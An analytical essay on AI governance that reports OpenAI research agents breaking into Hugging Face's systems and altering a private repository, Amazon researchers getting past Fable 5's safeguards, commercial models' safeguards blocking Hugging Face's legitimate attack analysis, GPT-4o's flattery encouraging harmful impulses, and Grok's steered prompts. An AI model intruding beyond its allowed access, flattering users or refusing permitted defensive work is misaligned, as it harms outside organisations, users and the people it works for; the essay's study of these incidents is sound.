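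The damage could have been much worse. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. According to its later timeline, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets. A Hugging Face engineer who worked on the investigation told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", which is the best argument against calling the incident a catastrophe.

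It is a weaker reply to the external-cost argument, because OpenAI did not choose the limit on the damage. Agents altered a private code repository at Hugging Face and proposed a change to its software, which was closed without going into use. Hugging Face distributes models to many other organisations, so an agent whose task rewarded sabotage would have been well placed to carry it out.

OpenAI also suffered losses from the incident. It mobilised staff across the company, rebuilt parts of its own network, and on 25 July stopped all work on the research model and its derivatives. A lab weighing a precaution in advance has reason to count only its own losses. Such a lab takes the precaution if its cost, *C*, is less than *dL*, where *d* is the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability of an accident and *L* is the lab's loss in an accident. For society as a whole, the precaution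 is worth taking if *C* is less than *d*(*L* + *H*), where *H* is everyone else's loss.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that pausing a test for a week costs a lab $2 million and cuts the chance of an accident by ten percentage points, and that an accident would cost the lab $10 million and outsiders $30 million. On average, the pause would save the lab only $1 million, so the lab continues the test, even though pausing would save the lab and outsiders $4 million combined. If the lab had to pay the outsiders' $30 million, pausing would save it more than it cost.

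OpenAI could have taken several precautions that look easy in hindsight. It could have stopped the run on 27 June, removed the tasks that no model had ever solved, or left some of its monitoring on. When OpenAI later ran its customer-facing review system on a set of the agents' records, the system flagged many of the dangerous actions. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune that watching agents' logs "sounds like 101 of agent monitoring". The need for these precautions was less obvious at the time, since a large research network produces many alarms and most of them reveal no real problem. The response to the discovery of 5 July is harder to excuse on those grounds, because responders had by then found a real compromise and still let the tests resume within two days.

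### What the law offers a victim

The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reports that Delangue asked OpenAI for the full record of what the agents did, so that researchers could study it, and for $100 million worth of computing power, so that Hugging Face's community could build defences. He did not sue, and liability only corrects a lab's incentives if somebody brings a claim. A victim may have many reasons not to, and in this field one of them is that the victim and the lab do business with each other.

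Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit law group, sued OpenAI in California on 29 September, after the Hugging Face intrusion. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, told Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, that he wanted legal mechanisms to tie an agent's harms to a responsible person or company. LASST makes the external-cost argument in its suit, alleging that OpenAI is "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making". OpenAI calls the case meritless, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*.

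LASST did not suffer the break-in itself, so it relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and argues that it had to divert work and resources to respond to the incident. A private plaintiff under that law can win an injunction or the return of money but not damages, so even a complete victory would change OpenAI's conduct without compensating anyone for the harm.

The group's other difficulty is proving state of mind. Computer-crime laws generally punish people who enter a system knowingly or on purpose, and OpenAI maintains that nobody there intended to do so. LASST replies that the agents themselves acted "knowingly" and that employees or officers caused the access with actual knowledge or "willful blindness". Its best evidence is the alarms of June and July. *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* (Atkins, 2026) summarises the claim as OpenAI knowing that its agents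 were running amok. The incident report supports the narrower claim that some staff knew about serious misbehaviour inside OpenAI's network, which does not establish that they knew the agents would attack another company.

A 2025 California law, AB 316, stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own. Plaintiffs must still prove the rest of their case, including that the defendant's conduct caused the harm.

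An ordinary negligence claim doesn't require intent. The victim has to show that the lab took less care than a reasonable developer would have, and that this caused a loss the law recognises. Both are hard to show here. The industry has hardly any settled standard of care, and if several labs made similar mistakes, each can say that it did what the others did. American courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses in negligence cases, and most of the loss at Hugging Face was staff time and disruption.

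Under strict liability, a lab would pay for the damage it caused however careful it had been, so there would be no need to argue about whether it took enough care. Courts already apply this rule to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting. Its main advantage is that it gives a lab a reason to consider how many dangerous tests to run, as well as how carefully to run each one. The main objection is that it would also burden tests done for safety, and a lab might respond by testing less. Extending the rule to harm from released models would weaken that objection, because a lab that skipped its tests would pay more in damages later.

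Government plaintiffs don't have to show that they lost anything themselves. Bonta's suit, filed on 16 November, accuses OpenAI of deficient safety procedures and of misleading the public. OpenAI answered that he was singling it out for a problem every major lab has found. Four days earlier, non-profits had sued five labs to freeze advanced AI development (Atkins, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*). That suit concerns catastrophes that have not happened, and courts are much more used to dealing with harm after it occurs.

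### Harms too large for any firm to pay

Liability works worst for the largest harms. A company can't pay more than it has, so any loss beyond that point costs it nothing extra. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, and *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), by the economist Steven Shavell, sets out the consequences. If a lab worth $500 billion runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of an accident that would cost $5 trillion, the expected harm is $5 billion, but the lab's own expected loss is at most $500 million. It would therefore refuse to spend $1 billion to remove the risk, even though doing so would prevent $5 billion in expected harm. The lab's expected loss would be smaller still if the accident killed the people who might have sued or destroyed the courts.

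The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a way around this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When an AI system causes a modest harm that could easily have been a disaster, he would have courts add punitive damages that reflect the risk of that disaster. The lab would then pay for its catastrophic risks after a near miss, while it still has the money. The Hugging Face intrusion looks like the sort of case he had in mind.

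Current law leaves little room for this. Punitive damages usually require malice or something close to it, and the US Supreme Court has said that they should rarely reach ten times the compensatory damages. If a court valued a victim's losses at $5 million, punitive damages of about $45 million would be near the limit, which is very little compared with a trillion-dollar risk. A court would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, and experts' estimates of that chance differ by large factors.

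Compulsory insurance is the usual alternative. An insurer has a reason to inspect a lab's test environment and charge more for a bad one. The policy also pays victims even if the lab goes bankrupt. The United States has required something similar of nuclear power since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each reactor's owner buys private insurance, all the owners contribute to a shared pool after a large accident, and the law caps their total liability, now at roughly $16 billion. Congress decides what to do about damage above the cap. The cap made nuclear power insurable but left the public bearing the risk of the worst accidents, and a similar cap for AI would do the same.

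Insurers also need losses that don't all happen at once. House fires are insurable partly because a fire in one home seldom causes another across town. A flaw in a widely used model, or in a contractor's test environment that several labs share, could lead many customers to file claims in the same week. The concentration of AI development in a few labs makes AI harder to insure in this respect, although it also means insurers have only a few labs to inspect.

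### Whether more labs, or fewer, would have helped

OpenAI's defenders can point out that after 20 July it told the public within a day, published a detailed report, invited outsiders in and later paused some of its training. Fortune noted that many people praised its candour. A small developer might not have kept the logs needed to reconstruct the intrusion. Somebody running an open-weight model on rented machines might never have admitted it, and Hugging Face at first thought that an unrestricted open-weight model might be responsible. If the field had fifty labs, the same accident could well have happened more often and gone unsolved.

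That reply is persuasive about detection but less so about disclosure. Hugging Face had already made the attack public when OpenAI found the connection, so OpenAI never had to decide whether to disclose an attack the public didn't know about. Three days after OpenAI's announcement, other AI executives were still pressing it for details, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026).

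OpenAI also set the terms of the outside investigation. Three researchers spent six days on its premises. They took no payment but accepted free use of its models, which they valued at about $400,000. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, excluded its own response from their remit and could remove non-public information from their report. METR stands by its findings and found OpenAI very forthcoming. But it acknowledges that while drafting the report it was aware that a bad experience might discourage labs from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its judgment calls.

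The report appeared on the forum LessWrong as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*. One reader there wanted a neutral body with the access and editorial freedom of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes. METR itself has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, including whether a lab's training had rewarded the behaviour and whether its planned fixes would work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

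A wider choice of developers helped Hugging Face in one way. When it tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the work, because records of a real attack look much like a request for help with one. Fortune later identified the models as Anthropic's. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model that it could run on its own machines, and finished the analysis in hours. It said such work would normally take days. If the only capable models had belonged to a few American labs, Hugging Face would have had to ask one of them for an exception during the emergency.

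## Claude Mythos: a company decides who may use a dangerous capability

Three months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic decided not to offer Claude Mythos Preview to the general public. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and Anthropic chose which organisations could use it.

### What the model could do

The best outside evidence comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. No earlier model had completed all 32, and the next best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged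 16.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the first simulation in six of ten attempts, up from three of ten for the April version. With so few attempts, that improvement could be luck. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes in total, the newer one would get six or more of them nearly one time in five. A second simulation, built around the kind of computers that control industrial equipment, provides better evidence of progress. The April version never finished it, and the newer one finished it in three of ten attempts.

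OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, so Anthropic was alone at this level for only about a month.

The simulated networks were easy targets because the model started with access, nobody was defending them, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. AISI therefore couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended organisation. But many real organisations are small and poorly defended.

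Anthropic made larger claims, saying the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. These totals come from the company, but it gave examples of flaws that the software's maintainers had already fixed.

### From a partner list to a public release

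On 7 April Anthropic launched a programme that let selected organisations use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and promised up to $100 million in free use. It had discussed the model with American officials, but presented the choice of partners as its own. It suggested that an independent body might eventually be better suited to such work.

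About 150 more organisations, in over 15 countries, joined the programme in June. The main criterion, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), was that a successful attack on the organisation's software could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A regional hospital would struggle to meet that standard. Anthropic acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need such tools, so the programme had reached at most about one in a thousand of them.

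In the same post, dated 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough to release such a model generally and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. A week later it released one, a successor that came in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 went to Glasswing partners with its hacking safeguards lifted. Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model, went on general sale with classifiers, separate AI systems that look for risky requests. When a classifier flags a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model answers instead.

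Anthropic said that this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. It also said that outside testers had found no universal jailbreak (a way past the safeguards that works for a wide range of harmful tasks), although AISI had made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic had doubled the staff working on safeguards in the month before the launch, so it may simply have finished them that week. But anyone who relied on the first post had at most seven days' notice, and the company itself decided that the safeguards were now good enough.

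### The suspension of Fable 5

The US government disagreed within three days. On the evening of Friday 12 June, it ordered Anthropic to cut off both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

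The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get past Fable 5's safeguards and have it identify software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was routine defensive work. In the company's tests, several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same demonstration. If those tests are right, the order removed very little danger, because anyone could still use the other models.

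Officials let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocked harmless programming work more often. It had also promised the government computing power for its research and early access to future models. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce" in its headline. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that Washington had put similar pressure on OpenAI, asking it to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

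An outside check did exist, and it was powerful enough to withdraw a product worldwide in an evening, but it was improvised. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected that officials gave no specific reasons in their letter. The company wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, but under a law with a transparent and fair procedure. A company would prefer an order it could contest, and officials with secret intelligence may sometimes have to act before they explain, but neither point justifies leaving the procedure unwritten. The warning came from Amazon, which is an investor in Anthropic, a Glasswing partner and a seller of Claude. Few organisations without such ties had both the skill and the standing to give such a warning.

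### How OpenAI and Anthropic now ration access

OpenAI made a similar choice in September, weeks after Altman's podcast warning about trading away liberty for safety. It offered GPT-6 Astra widely but kept the model's advanced hacking abilities from most users. Anthropic had begun more cautiously, keeping the public from using Mythos Preview at all, even for work unrelated to security. OpenAI's method restricts ordinary users less, but it depends on safeguards that can tell a dangerous request from a harmless one. With a closed list of partners, the main worry is that a partner will misuse the model or lose control of an account.

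In October, Anthropic turned its list into an application process. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers:

| Tier | Work allowed | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to attacks, checking and ranking flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised attacks that test an organisation's defences | Organisations only | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
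| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations only | Up to 25 | None |

The US government helps to review every application for the top tier. For the middle tier, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof must have been a registered business for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers, and show evidence of recent client work. These are sensible requirements for access to a hacking tool, and many licensing authorities set similar ones. But those authorities usually answer to a legislature, and applicants they reject can appeal to somebody else, while a firm that Anthropic rejects may reapply to Anthropic after seven days. Anthropic also reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees a breach of its policies.

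### What a head start buys

The case for restricting access is that if attackers and defenders get the tool on the same day, attackers have the advantage. A tool that finds flaws is equally useful for repairing and exploiting them, but repairs take longer. The defender has to confirm the flaw, write a fix that breaks nothing else, and get everyone to install it, while an attacker needs only one machine that nobody has updated.

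In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards. That estimate may have been too long, given GPT-5.5's results and AISI's finding that open-weight models trailed the frontier in hacking by four to seven months.

Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June. Customers of Claude Security, a product that then ran on a publicly available model, had patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, according to CyberScoop. At that rate, fixing 10,000 would take more than 14 weeks, and the partners would meanwhile be finding new ones. This estimate is rough because the two counts cover different users and probably different kinds of flaw. It suggests that a lead of several months is long enough to fix a lot of software, but not all of it.

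People outside the programme also benefited, because when Microsoft or the Linux maintainers repair a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* explains that Anthropic later upgraded Claude Security to run on Mythos 5, so business customers could have their code scanned without using the restricted model directly. The benefit is smallest for organisations with old equipment or custom software that no Glasswing partner maintains.

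Restricting who may use a model does not protect anyone from the lab that built it. Anthropic's draft announcement of Mythos leaked through a misconfigured publishing system, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. During tests that year, the company's models also entered the systems of three outside organisations, with no customer involved.

### Who was left out

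All eleven named launch partners have their headquarters in the United States. NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, reportedly gained access only with the June expansion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Ten days later the export order cut off everyone, and American organisations got Mythos 5 back first. A European bank that had built its defences around the model would have depended for access on decisions by Anthropic and the US government that it had no say in.

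Anthropic acknowledged that power, water and healthcare were poorly represented at first. Public bodies run many of these services, often with small security teams. They could still use the weaker models that Mythos Preview had just overtaken, as the government of Alberta did to search its own systems for flaws.

Smaller security companies also had to compete with CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks without the best tool. Price has become less of an obstacle. Mythos Preview cost partners $25 per million input tokens once their free credits ran out, while Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a starting price of $8 for the more capable model the company released in November. Organisations that can afford the model may still lack the documents to qualify for it.

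The harm to those left out is hard to measure because nobody can identify which break-ins earlier access would have prevented.

### Openness and the problem of recall

Andy Konwinski, a computer scientist who co-founded the data company Databricks, objects to the whole arrangement in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. He accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons, but he complains that private companies have started to govern who may work at the frontier and which research they may do. Universities that produced much of the underlying science have little access to the best systems. He thinks this makes everyone less safe, because outsiders who can test a claim are the ones who find its mistakes.

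Konwinski's main example is an Anthropic policy that could silently weaken Fable 5's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company reversed course after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". Konwinski objected to Anthropic's assumption that the decision was its to make. The episode also shows how easily safety controls can serve commercial ends, since a company that can refuse a hacker's request can use the same power to hinder a competitor.

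Konwinski wants a research commons funded by public and philanthropic money, with frontier-scale computing and access to the best models. He admits its budget would not match those of the largest labs. It would let many more people study these systems, but somebody would still have to decide which members could use a model capable of taking over a company's network. A public institution could make that decision under published rules and allow appeals. This would answer much of his objection without giving everyone access to the model.

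He also compares AI to the internet, which flourished because its founders kept the protocols open. The comparison works better for research than for hacking tools. Early protocol designers largely assumed that users could trust one another, and engineers have spent decades adding the missing security.

A more radical answer is to publish the weights, so that every hospital and small firm can defend itself without asking permission. The main reply is that nobody can recall weights once they are published. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in an evening and brought it back with a new classifier. If it had published the weights, every copy would have kept running on its owner's machine. The owner could also have left out the classifiers, which are separate programs, and retrained the model to stop refusing. When nobody knows how dangerous a model is, a lab has good reason to wait, since it can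 still publish six months later.

It is a weaker reason for waiting indefinitely. Once another developer has published an equally capable model, keeping the first one closed mostly inconveniences defenders. If a model can be recalled, its users can also lose access without warning, as Fable 5's users did. Hugging Face could analyse the July attack quickly because it had an open-weight model that no company could switch off or block.

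The small number of labs favours the incumbents. A head start lasts only as long as every developer with a comparable model holds back, which is more likely with five companies than with fifty. Having so few labs also leaves a rejected applicant with few other companies to ask.

### A weakness in the new encryption

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new attack on the mathematics behind two encryption standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Governments and companies are adopting both because a large quantum computer could break much of the encryption now in use.

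The standards rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Certain problems about lattices, such as finding the grid point nearest to a given location, seem to be extremely hard even for a quantum computer. The new method is asymptotically faster than earlier ones, meaning that it is faster once the problem is large enough. For example, if an old method takes *n*² steps to solve a problem of size *n* and a new one takes 1,000*n*, the new one is faster only when *n* exceeds 1,000. At size 100, the new method needs 100,000 steps and the old one needs 10,000.

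Real encryption keys are far too small for Anthropic's method to have an advantage. Outside reviewers told NPR (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026) that an attack would need at least 2 to the power of 1,000 quantum bits. A machine that large would need many more atoms than the observable universe contains. The finding does not affect RSA, an older encryption method widely used on the internet.

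The finding still reduced Anthropic's long-term confidence in structured lattices, according to a company statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026). These lattices have a repeating pattern that makes encryption faster but might also give an attacker something to exploit. Three companion papers raised the company's confidence in unstructured lattices, which are slower.

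Cryptographers learned of the result after a workshop at MIT in mid-November, and Anthropic shared drafts with some of them and with the US government. Everyone else heard only rumours. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote of a coming breakthrough that would not endanger deployed systems, and an Anthropic engineer linked to the website of an unfamiliar emergency panel. Some experts blamed the lack of information for needless panic online and in boardrooms, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). Toby Murray, a professor at the University of Melbourne, said there had been "little reason to keep it secret for so long", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says no immediate threat uncovered by encryption flaws*. That is easier to say afterwards, and Anthropic had a good reason to stay silent until it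 had tested whether the attack extended to real systems.

A practical attack would have made the company's position much more uncomfortable. Whoever knew of it first could read stolen messages, forge signatures or bet against the shares of exposed companies. Telling one government would give its spies the same opportunity, while telling everybody would alert criminals years before most organisations could switch to an alternative. In an earlier case, IBM's designers knew of a powerful code-breaking technique in 1974 and kept it secret at the request of the US National Security Agency. Academics published it independently some 16 years later.

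Outsiders can check a published proof without access to the model that found it, which makes mathematics easier to oversee than most of a lab's work. But they can check only what the lab publishes, and Anthropic said it was releasing "the most impactful" papers. If several labs had comparable models, a serious weakness would be less likely to stay secret, but more likely to reach someone who would exploit it.

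The emergency panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, has 21 researchers from MIT, Stanford and elsewhere who can quickly assess a claimed attack and tell the public how worried to be. It confirmed that this attack was impractical, warned that improvements were likely, and advised organisations to combine schemes based on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break all of them. According to Báo Quảng Ninh's *Anthropic phát hiện phương pháp lý thuyết*, it also called for continued work with AI labs and more investment in code-breaking research.

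The group does not appear to have the power to make a lab share a finding or to make anyone replace a weak standard. It reviewed this finding because Anthropic chose to share it. Even with a prompt warning, replacing encryption would take a long time. American federal agencies have until 2035 to finish moving to the new encryption, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. Hours before the papers came out, two members of Congress were still asking for a classified briefing on whether AI could break the codes that protect federal networks.

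## ChatGPT and Grok in 2025: one company's change reaches every user

With Mythos, Anthropic decided who could use a model. A lab can also change how a model behaves for its existing users, sometimes without telling them. OpenAI did this to ChatGPT in April 2025 and soon regretted it. Elon Musk's company, then called xAI, did it to Grok several times that year, and it is harder to tell which of those changes were mistakes.

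### The flattering version of ChatGPT

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the update also fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, citing Bloomberg, reports that when a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations about going hungry, ChatGPT supplied them.

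The fault came from reinforcement learning, in which OpenAI scores a model's answers using several reward signals that measure, for example, whether an answer is correct, safe or popular with users. The company chooses how much each signal counts. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked useful alone but had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

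A made-up example shows how that can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 out of 10 on the main signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If approval counts for a fifth of the total score, the honest answer gets 7.4 and the flattering one 6.6. If approval counts for half, the honest answer gets 6.5 and the flattering one 7.5. They tie when approval counts for a third, so a modest change in the weights can change which kind of answer the model learns to give.

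OpenAI's automated tests looked good before the launch, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. None of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' reaction and launched anyway, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". The user trial was unlikely to catch sycophancy because, like the new reward signal, it relied on whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery.

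By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the old version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Most users therefore had the flattering version for three to five days.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, about half of today's figure. If encouragement to act on impulse could have endangered one in 10,000 of them, that would be 50,000 people, and a trial with 10,000 users would have included about one. OpenAI did not estimate in either of its accounts how many people the update harmed.

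OpenAI had not announced the change in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. It has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let behavioural problems block a launch, even when users like the new version. It also said it was exploring "democratic feedback" on ChatGPT's default behaviour, but OpenAI alone decided to launch the change and later to withdraw it.

### Grok in May and July

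Grok answers questions in public on X, Musk's social network. Changing its system prompt requires no retraining, so one person with access can alter its replies to everyone.

Somebody changed Grok's instructions at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025. Grok then began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa with people who had asked about unrelated subjects. A South African court had found in February that the claims had no validity, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI blames Grok's "white genocide" responses on unauthorized update* (2025). In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said the change was unauthorised, had bypassed its review process, and had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised a 24-hour monitoring team and began publishing Grok's system prompts. It did not name the person responsible or publish the instruction.

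The second incident began at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, according to an xAI statement quoted in The Post Millennial. Grok praised Hitler, made generalisations about people with Jewish surnames, and once called itself "MechaHitler". The update responsible was live for 16 hours, according to xAI's apology, quoted in The Hill's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy*.

xAI blamed outdated instructions that had returned through code separate from the model. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced the three lines that xAI singled out. They instructed Grok not to fear offending politically correct people, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to keep the reply engaging. xAI said these lines led Grok to reinforce hate speech that other users had already posted in a thread.

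That same week, users noticed that a new version, Grok 4, sometimes searched for Musk's own posts before answering questions on subjects like abortion or the war in Gaza. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, got the same result on his first attempt, when he asked which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. The published system prompt did not tell Grok 4 to do this. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that, when asked what it "thinks", the model inferred that it should match the views of xAI or Musk. The wording of the question did matter, as asking whom "one" should support, instead of "you", produced a longer answer that drew on a range of sources. By 15 July, xAI had added an instruction not to base answers on Musk's stated beliefs.

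### Telling an error from an owner's preference

The GPT-4o update was an error rather than an owner's preference, because the people in charge did not want its result. OpenAI's published principles already discouraged sycophancy, and the company withdrew the update although this did some damage to its reputation. But a version that users like is also good for business, so the company had a commercial reason to trust the trial over its own testers.

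The South African episode happened because somebody wrote an instruction about a particular political topic, not because of an accident of training. It is unclear who wrote the instruction and on whose authority. Musk had previously accused South Africa's leaders of "openly pushing for genocide of white people", according to SpaceDaily. That is consistent with an order from Musk, but equally consistent with an employee trying to please or embarrass him. Grok gave one user the explanation that its creators had instructed it to discuss the topic, and gave another the explanation that a rogue employee was responsible. Neither answer settles the question, because Grok had no independent information about who had edited its prompt.

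The antisemitic posts look more like an error. The three lines show that somebody wanted a provocative chatbot, but not that anyone wanted it to praise Hitler, and xAI had little to gain from that. Grok 4's searches may not have reflected anyone's instructions. But outsiders can see only the published prompt and the model's behaviour, so they cannot rule out that something in its training encouraged the habit.

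The best evidence of an owner's preference comes from a smaller episode, because the owner said he wanted a change before it happened. When a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, it named misinformation and disinformation. Musk said he would "fix that by morning". The answer then changed to low fertility rates, a favourite concern of his, according to Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025).

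The New York Times looked for a wider pattern by putting 41 political questions to Grok under the different system prompts xAI used over time. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes the method, which isolates the effect of the instructions. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half the questions and to the left on about a third, according to FlowingData (2025). The shift to the right supports the suspicion that xAI was steering Grok towards Musk's politics, though the shift to the left on other questions suggests that he had only rough control over the result, at least through the prompt.

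Newspaper owners have long influenced what their papers print, and readers can take that into account. Grok's users had less reason to consider Musk's influence because he advertised the chatbot as "maximally truth-seeking".

### When mistakes stop being independent

A fault in a widely used model also reaches people through the institutions that rely on it. Suppose ten banks each assess the same 1,000 creditworthy applicants, and each bank wrongly rejects 5 percent of them. The banks make 500 mistakes in total, but who suffers depends on whether the mistakes are independent.

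| | Ten independent models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections in total | 500 | 500 |
| Applicants whom no bank wrongly rejects | About 599 | 950 |
| Applicants whom at least one bank wrongly rejects | About 401 | 50 |
| Applicants whom all ten banks wrongly reject | Practically none | 50 |

With independent models, the chance that all ten banks wrongly reject a particular applicant is 0.05^10, or about one in ten trillion. With a shared model, it is one in twenty. Sharing a model means fewer people are wrongly rejected by at least one bank, but those who are gain nothing by applying to another. The same logic applies to labs that share a testing contractor.

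Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan formalized this problem in 2021 as "algorithmic monoculture", according to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026). Using models from different companies may not fully solve it, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If they had picked randomly among the three wrong answers, they would have matched a third of the time. In a second dataset, with 349 models and more answer choices per question, the figure was 42 percent, against about 13 percent by chance.

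When models erred, those from the same company were more likely to give the same wrong answer. More accurate models were too, even when different companies had built them. If that still holds, the best models may be the least useful as checks on one another. The models in the study are now old, but *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) likewise warns that counting providers may overstate how diverse a set of models is.

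Jo (2026) objects in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that such findings depend heavily on how much agreement one expects. One wrong answer to a multiple-choice question may be much more tempting than the others, so even unrelated models would often choose it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. The 60 percent figure is therefore weak evidence about why models agree. But an applicant whom every bank rejects is no better off if the banks' models made the same mistake independently.

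Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market using real résumés. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If 20 firms had picked their interviewees at random, only about 0.3 percent of applicants would have got no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job.

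The results were less gloomy once the simulation limited each firm to one hire. Applicants who found jobs did best, on average, when all the firms used the same model, because favoured applicants received several offers and could pick the job they liked most. A shared model reduced the advantage of applying widely. With a shared model, sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about twice as likely to find a job, compared with about seven times as likely when firms chose at random. Firms did worst with one shared model and best when each used a recent model from a different company. Those recent models made similar mistakes, but accuracy mattered more than variety.

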